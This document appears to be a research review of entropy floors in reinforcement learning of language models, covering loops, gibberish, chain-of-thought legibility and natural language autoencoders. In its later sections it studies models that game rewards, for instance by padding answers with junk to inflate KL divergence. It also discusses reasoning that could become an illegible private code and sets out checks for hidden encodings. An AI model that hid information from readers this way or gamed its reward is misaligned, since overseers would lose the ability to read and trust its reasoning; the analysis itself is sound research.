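For exact repetition, a penalty on long repeated sequences probably makes an entropy floor redundant in most training runs. The penalty measures repetition directly, and Yeo and colleagues compared training with and without it. Nobody has run the same comparison to see whether a per-token floor prevents loops. The penalty stops helping when a policy is so certain that every sampled answer loops in the same way, because equal penalties cancel out under GRPO. A floor in place from the start could keep some answers from looping, so that the penalties differ. The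 Phi-4 recipe is close to combining a repetition penalty with a floor, but it uses an entropy bonus that has no threshold.

Early stopping saves computation with or without an entropy floor, but if both are used, their thresholds must be compatible. Unlikelihood training could replace a floor for loops that are already near-certain, but it would need exemptions for legitimate repetition.

After training, a modest decoding penalty and an entropy floor can work together. When a policy at a floor of 0.1 nats chooses between continuing a loop and leaving it, the log-odds of continuing are 3.87. Subtracting 2 from the looping token's score lowers its probability to 0.87, so top-p sampling at 0.9 can again select the token that leaves the loop. At log-odds of 18, the same penalty would have almost no effect. A penalty that grows with each repetition works without a floor, so it is a simpler choice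 than retraining with one if the only goal is to stop a finished model from looping. However, it cannot stop the model from learning to loop during training if the reward favours looping.

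## Whether a floor keeps the text readable

An entropy floor penalises repetitive loops but not strings of random words, which are also unreadable. Whether a floor leaves the text legible, meaning that a human reader can follow it, depends on where the policy puts the uncertainty that the floor requires. None of the experiments below trained a model with an entropy floor, but they show what can happen to text when entropy rises for other reasons, and what keeps text readable when training doesn't reward readability.

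### Sensible alternatives and random tokens

A policy can reach a floor of 0.1 nats by spreading 0.55 per cent of its probability evenly over a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens. Each of those tokens is so unlikely that a little probability adds a lot of entropy. To reach the same floor by moving probability to a single good alternative, the policy has to move 2.05 per cent.

The table compares these options for a policy whose entropy equals the floor at every position. A departure is any token other than the most likely one. The last column uses the earlier example of a ten-token sentence that has begun to repeat. All figures are original calculations.

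| Where the uncertainty goes | Probability taken from the top token | Average departures in 500 tokens | Average further copies of the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alternative | 2.05% | 10 | 4.3 |
| Ten equally likely alternatives | 1.31% | 6.6 | 7.1 |
| 100 equally likely alternatives | 0.98% | 4.9 | 9.7 |
| The whole vocabulary | 0.55% | 2.8 | 18 |

Ten departures can be harmless if each one replaces "large" with "big". In the last row, about 94 per cent of 500-token outputs contain at least one random token, which might be a Cyrillic word ending or a fragment of code, and the model must then continue from it. The noisy policy is also the worst at ending loops, because it departs from them least often.

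Training favours the policy that chooses sensible alternatives if the reward tolerates synonyms, and the noisy policy if the reward treats every departure from the correct text as an error, as in the earlier example of a 500-token output with only one correct version.

Sampling settings can hide the noise in a finished model. At a temperature of 0.6, about one in 30,000 of the noisy policy's 500-token outputs would contain a random token, and top-p sampling at 0.99 would remove random tokens altogether. But the policy could escape a loop only by producing a random token. Raising the temperature to 1.5 would instead make more than 60 per cent of its tokens random.

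A policy can meet an entropy floor by spreading a little probability over many unlikely tokens. Leaving unlikely tokens out of the entropy sum prevents this only if it removes a large share of the vocabulary. AEnt removes a third, and the policy could still reach 0.1 nats by spreading 0.57 per cent of its probability over the remaining tokens. A stricter rule would count only the tokens that the reference model considers plausible, and would always include that model's top two tokens so that the penalty still works inside a repetitive loop.

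A KL penalty also favours the sensible policy over the noisy one, though only weakly at common coefficients. Suppose the reference model gives the top token a probability of 98 per cent, one sensible alternative 1.99 per cent and all other tokens together 0.01 per cent. The noisy policy then has a KL divergence of about 0.037 nats per token, and the sensible policy has almost none. With a coefficient of 0.001, the penalty lowers the noisy policy's reward by about 0.018 over 500 tokens, while the reward for a correct answer is typically 1.

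### Gibberish as entropy rises

In *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multi-Modal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Huang, Qu and colleagues describe a training run in which rising entropy came with unreadable text. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images and text, on problems in subjects such as geometry, physics and chart reading. Their baseline was DAPO, a variant of GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit, without a KL penalty. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

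Without control on entropy, the model soon began to write gibberish. In the published sample, it discusses one option in a geometry question sensibly, then switches mid-sentence to word fragments from several languages mixed with code. Entropy rose sharply at the same time, so the researchers added a penalty on entropy, which has the opposite effect to a floor. The table gives average accuracy on eight sets of problems.

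| Coefficient of the entropy penalty | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 49.0 |
| 0.02 | 52.7 |
| 0.04 | 54.3 |
| 0.06 | 55.0 |
| 0.08 | 55.0 |

Even the run without a penalty scored well above the untrained model's 38.3 per cent, so it must still have given many correct answers. A moderately good score is therefore not evidence that the text is readable.

Huang and colleagues blame the coarse reward, which credits every token of a nonsensical answer that happens to end in the right result. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately. The higher clipping limit may have contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Jin, Gao and colleagues trained a mathematics model with the same limit, and it improved even as its entropy rose.

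A floor would have been inactive during this collapse, as in the earlier cases of excess entropy. However, a floor with too strong a penalty could overshoot and push the policy towards that state. *Entropy Regularizing Activation* needed an upper limit for a similar reason. A trainer who adds a floor should therefore also watch for entropy that keeps rising after the penalty has switched off.

### Correct answers among nonsense tokens

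A model can still write nonsense after training, even when it answers correctly. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes a project from the autumn 2025 cohort of SPAR, an AI safety research programme, that investigated which training pressures make a model's written reasoning hard to read. The researchers used GRPO and mathematics problems to train small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Another language model, Grok 4 Fast, rated the text from 0 to 100 for qualities such as grammar, word choice and ease of understanding.

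The clearest loss of readability came from combining a sampling temperature of 1.5 with an entropy bonus of 0.005. The 1.5-billion-parameter model inserted more and more strange tokens into its solutions to grade-school problems, but its accuracy held steady or improved, and the steps between those tokens remained coherent. Some of the tokens, including "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", appeared in several independent runs. Removing the bonus or lowering the temperature to 1.3 left little or no strange text.

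The model seems to have learned to ignore its own gibberish. If so, the reward did not discourage the gibberish, since the final answer was right either way, and the bonus rewarded the extra entropy. The researchers suggest checking this by training a model on the same text with the nonsense deleted, but they did not do so.

The bonus in these runs was the entropy summed over the whole answer, with no threshold, so additional nonsense always increased it. With a floor of 0.1 nats, the policy would get no further reward for entropy once it reached the floor. If training didn't overshoot, a policy that met the floor entirely through noise would average about three random tokens in 500. That is still too many for good prose, but the floor would be much better than a bonus with no limit.

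High temperature alone may cause the problem. In a longer run on about 64,000 harder problems, a model trained at a temperature of 1.5 with no entropy bonus eventually wrote occasional nonsense, even when sampled at a temperature of 1. The researchers were not sure why this happened without a bonus when the earlier runs had needed one to produce nonsense. They also could not explain why a comparison model trained at a temperature of 1 was less readable than the 1.5 model on questions it got wrong.

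Another experiment rewarded the model for moving away from the reference model by giving the KL penalty a negative coefficient. The model often solved the problem in ordinary language and then added a long stretch of junk, in one case hundreds of repeated punctuation marks. This was apparently an easy way to increase the divergence without risking a wrong answer. At a sampling temperature of 0.3, the text often stayed readable to the end of training.

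This result makes it more plausible that a model would meet a floor on average entropy by adding filler, as described earlier. But the filler would have to be random, because repeated punctuation soon becomes predictable and would lower the average.

### Pressure on length

The SPAR researchers expected that limiting the length of answers would produce compressed, unreadable reasoning. It mostly produced worse reasoning. Their reward was

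r = c − 0.002 · |n − n_target|

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, n is the length of the response in tokens and n_target is the budget. Missing the budget by 500 tokens cancels the reward for a correct answer.

When a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a mixture of 10-token and 500-token budgets, its answers to the 10-token problems shrank to about 270 tokens. Its accuracy was 86.5 per cent on those problems and 88.8 per cent on the 500-token ones. In a longer run with a budget of 50 tokens for every problem, the model largely stopped calculating and aimed for a length of exactly 50 tokens. Another run lowered the budget gradually and allowed a margin of 50 tokens either way. By the end, answers were about 180 tokens long and generally legible, but accuracy had fallen from a peak of 80 per cent to 47 per cent.

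Demanding more text than a model needs may be riskier for readability. A developer who trained Qwen3-4B to forecast events saw its reasoning get shorter during training and added a penalty to keep it near a target length. A target of 1,000 tokens, give or take 200, led to strange, rambling language, and a target around 1,600 produced complete nonsense. A looser target of 600, give or take 400, did not cause these problems. The nonsense appeared sooner at higher temperatures. The developer had deleted the logs, so this is only an anecdote, but it fits the idea that a model pads its text with whatever the reward doesn't penalise.

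### Whether the odd text does any work

If unreadable text helps a model reach the right answer, removing it could lower the reward. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) tested 14 models on difficult science questions. DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mixed random words and foreign characters into their reasoning, then wrote a clear final answer. Claude models' reasoning was more legible. In one chemistry extract, "benzene" became "cover robenzene", and unrelated words interrupted the argument.

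Jose then took reasoning written by QwQ, cut it off where it became illegible and made the model answer immediately. Accuracy fell by 53 per cent, which suggests the discarded text mattered. But the cut also removed any clear reasoning that came later and left the model with less text. A fairer comparison would cut equally long, readable reasoning at the same points.

In a second test, Jose sampled 100 answers from QwQ to each question and compared the legibility of the reasoning with whether the answer was correct. The two were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.061. If the strange words had formed a private language that helped the model reason better, the less readable attempts should have been correct more often.

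Some of the illegibility may not have come from training. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated the R1 part of the experiment with the same code but a different company running the model. The average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.30. No answer scored above 5, whereas 29.4 per cent had scored above 7 in the original. Both companies apparently stored the model at the same reduced numerical precision, so precision alone does not explain the gap.

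The rerun weakens the evidence about R1 more than it weakens the truncation test, which used QwQ. It also matters for comparing models with and without a floor, because if the two models run on different software, a difference in readability might have nothing to do with training.

OpenAI's o3 has produced phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" in its reasoning. One contributor to the discussion of *the unintelligibility is ours*, an online essay about such text, argues that this is unlikely to be an efficient code, since efficiency gives no reason to write the same word twice in a row. On this view, o3's language drifted because nothing rewarded it for staying close to normal writing. Another contributor compares such reasoning to private notes, which turn into a shorthand only their writer can read.

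In a separate exchange, two people agreed that o3's repeated words looked useless but disagreed about the rest of its odd text, which one of them thought served a purpose. If they are right about the repeats, a floor could break up such loops without harming the model's reasoning. None of these studies reports token entropy, so it is unclear whether a floor would suppress or encourage the other odd words.

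### When readable text is the whole purpose

Natural language autoencoders provide a stricter test, because their text is useful only if people can read it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced them at Anthropic to study what a language model represents internally. An activation is the list of numbers inside a model as it processes a token. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a written description. A second copy, the reconstructor, predicts the numbers from that description alone.

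The verbaliser's reward is

r = −‖a − R(z)‖²

where a is the activation, z is the description and R(z) is the reconstructor's attempt. Reinforcement learning trains the verbaliser to increase this reward, while the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The researchers report success as the fraction of variance explained. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average activation.

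Nothing in the formula rewards readable English, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. The researchers use two safeguards against this. First, Claude Opus 4.5 writes short summaries of text snippets, and both models get supervised training on pairs of summaries and activations before reinforcement learning begins. This brings the fraction of variance explained to about 0.3 to 0.4, and the style of the summaries persists through later training. Second, a KL penalty keeps the verbaliser close to its starting version.

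The start appears to matter a great deal, because in early experiments without it, some runs degenerated into garbled text even as reconstruction improved. With both safeguards, the trained systems explained 60 to 80 per cent of the variance, and people could still read the descriptions, but writing quality declined steadily during training. The reward applied a logarithm to the reconstruction error. Informal tests without the logarithm produced much better writing for the same quality of reconstruction, though training was slower.

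To look for a hidden code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, and the gap did not widen during training. If the descriptions had contained a code that depended on exact wording, these changes would have made reconstruction much worse. The researchers still think enough further training might produce such a code.

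An entropy floor could not replace either safeguard. Suppose the verbaliser swapped every token for a different one according to a fixed rule, and the reconstructor learned to reverse the swap. The descriptions would become gibberish, but the reward and the token entropy at every position would stay the same. A KL penalty would detect the change. A floor of 0.1 nats wouldn't interfere much with the code, since each token from a vocabulary of 150,000 can carry up to 11.9 nats.

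### Length and repetition in the descriptions

Follow-up experiments suggest that much of the readable text contributes little to the reward. One researcher trained versions of the system on Qwen3-8B, penalising each token in a description. With a penalty of 0.001 per token, descriptions were 28 per cent shorter and the fraction of variance explained rose by 0.007. With a penalty of 0.002, they were about 40 per cent shorter and the fraction fell by 0.015. With a penalty of 0.03, the model usually repeated only the last few words of the original passage and occasionally wrote nothing.

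Some of the saving came from terser wording, and the experiment did not separate that from leaving information out. The runs lasted only 250 steps, and by mistake the reconstructor did not train during them. Corrected runs at two of the penalties gave similar results. The researcher suggests that the unnecessary text remains partly because the KL penalty favours it and nothing strongly discourages it.

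Another team tested how quickly reinforcement learning removes useless repetition. They added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to the end of every description that Claude wrote for the initial supervised training. The verbaliser learned to reproduce the sentence reliably, but it disappeared within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, about 12 per cent of the run. The sentence was the same in every description, so it gave the reconstructor no information about the activation, and it used up part of a 150-token limit.

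This was repetition across outputs, not a loop, but a loop would waste the limited space in the same way. A reward that falls when tokens are wasted might discourage loops without any entropy term. Most tasks don't have such a reward, because a reward for correct answers rarely depends on what each sentence contributes.

### Readable text can be false

Readable text can still be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their descriptions often made false claims about the passage the model was reading, and that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. A description might name a particular Korean king when the passage only discussed records from his dynasty. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about specific details. An independent version of the method made similar mistakes, such as describing Sarah and her marbles when the problem was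 about Alice and her apples.

Such text can still be useful. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions showed that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. The researchers recommend looking for themes that recur across several tokens and checking important claims by other means.

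The Carthage team also tested whether good reconstruction requires true descriptions. They trained two systems based on Qwen2.5-7B. One began with Claude's normal summaries and the other with summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with false statements, such as the claim that a Latin American textile craft came from medieval Portuguese fishing villages. Claude then judged how many claims in the resulting descriptions were plausible, meaning they matched the passage.

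| Supervised start | Variance explained before RL | Variance explained after RL | Plausible claims before RL (%) | Plausible claims after RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21 | 7.6 |
| False summaries | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.7 |

After reinforcement learning, the two systems reconstructed activations almost equally well, though one made about ten times as many plausible claims as the other. In the normal system, training raised the reward but made the descriptions less accurate. The false summaries usually still quoted the last word of the passage correctly, which may have been enough to reconstruct much of the activation. A system trained only on the final paragraph of each description, which covers that word, reached 0.67.

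These were small systems, and even the normal one was much less accurate than Anthropic's. The team reports that in Anthropic's Opus 4.6 descriptions, 64 per cent of thematic claims were plausible, compared with 28 per cent of claims about named people or things and 24 per cent of finer details. But the Opus system explained less of the variance, at 0.61. A high reward therefore did not reliably indicate accuracy, either across systems or within one.

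A floor could introduce false statements into text that remains easy to read. Huang and colleagues point out that a model is often nearly certain of a number it has read from a diagram, such as an angle of 25 degrees. Suppose a floor of 0.1 nats makes the model give about 2 per cent probability to one plausible alternative for each such fact. A text containing 50 of these facts, each a single token long, would then have about a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one wrong. A reward that checks those facts would work against the floor, but many rewards check only the final answer.

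Sensible alternatives keep prose readable, but in a statement of fact they can be worse than noise. A reader will notice "an angle of Schedulers degrees" at once but will probably miss the error in "an angle of 35 degrees".
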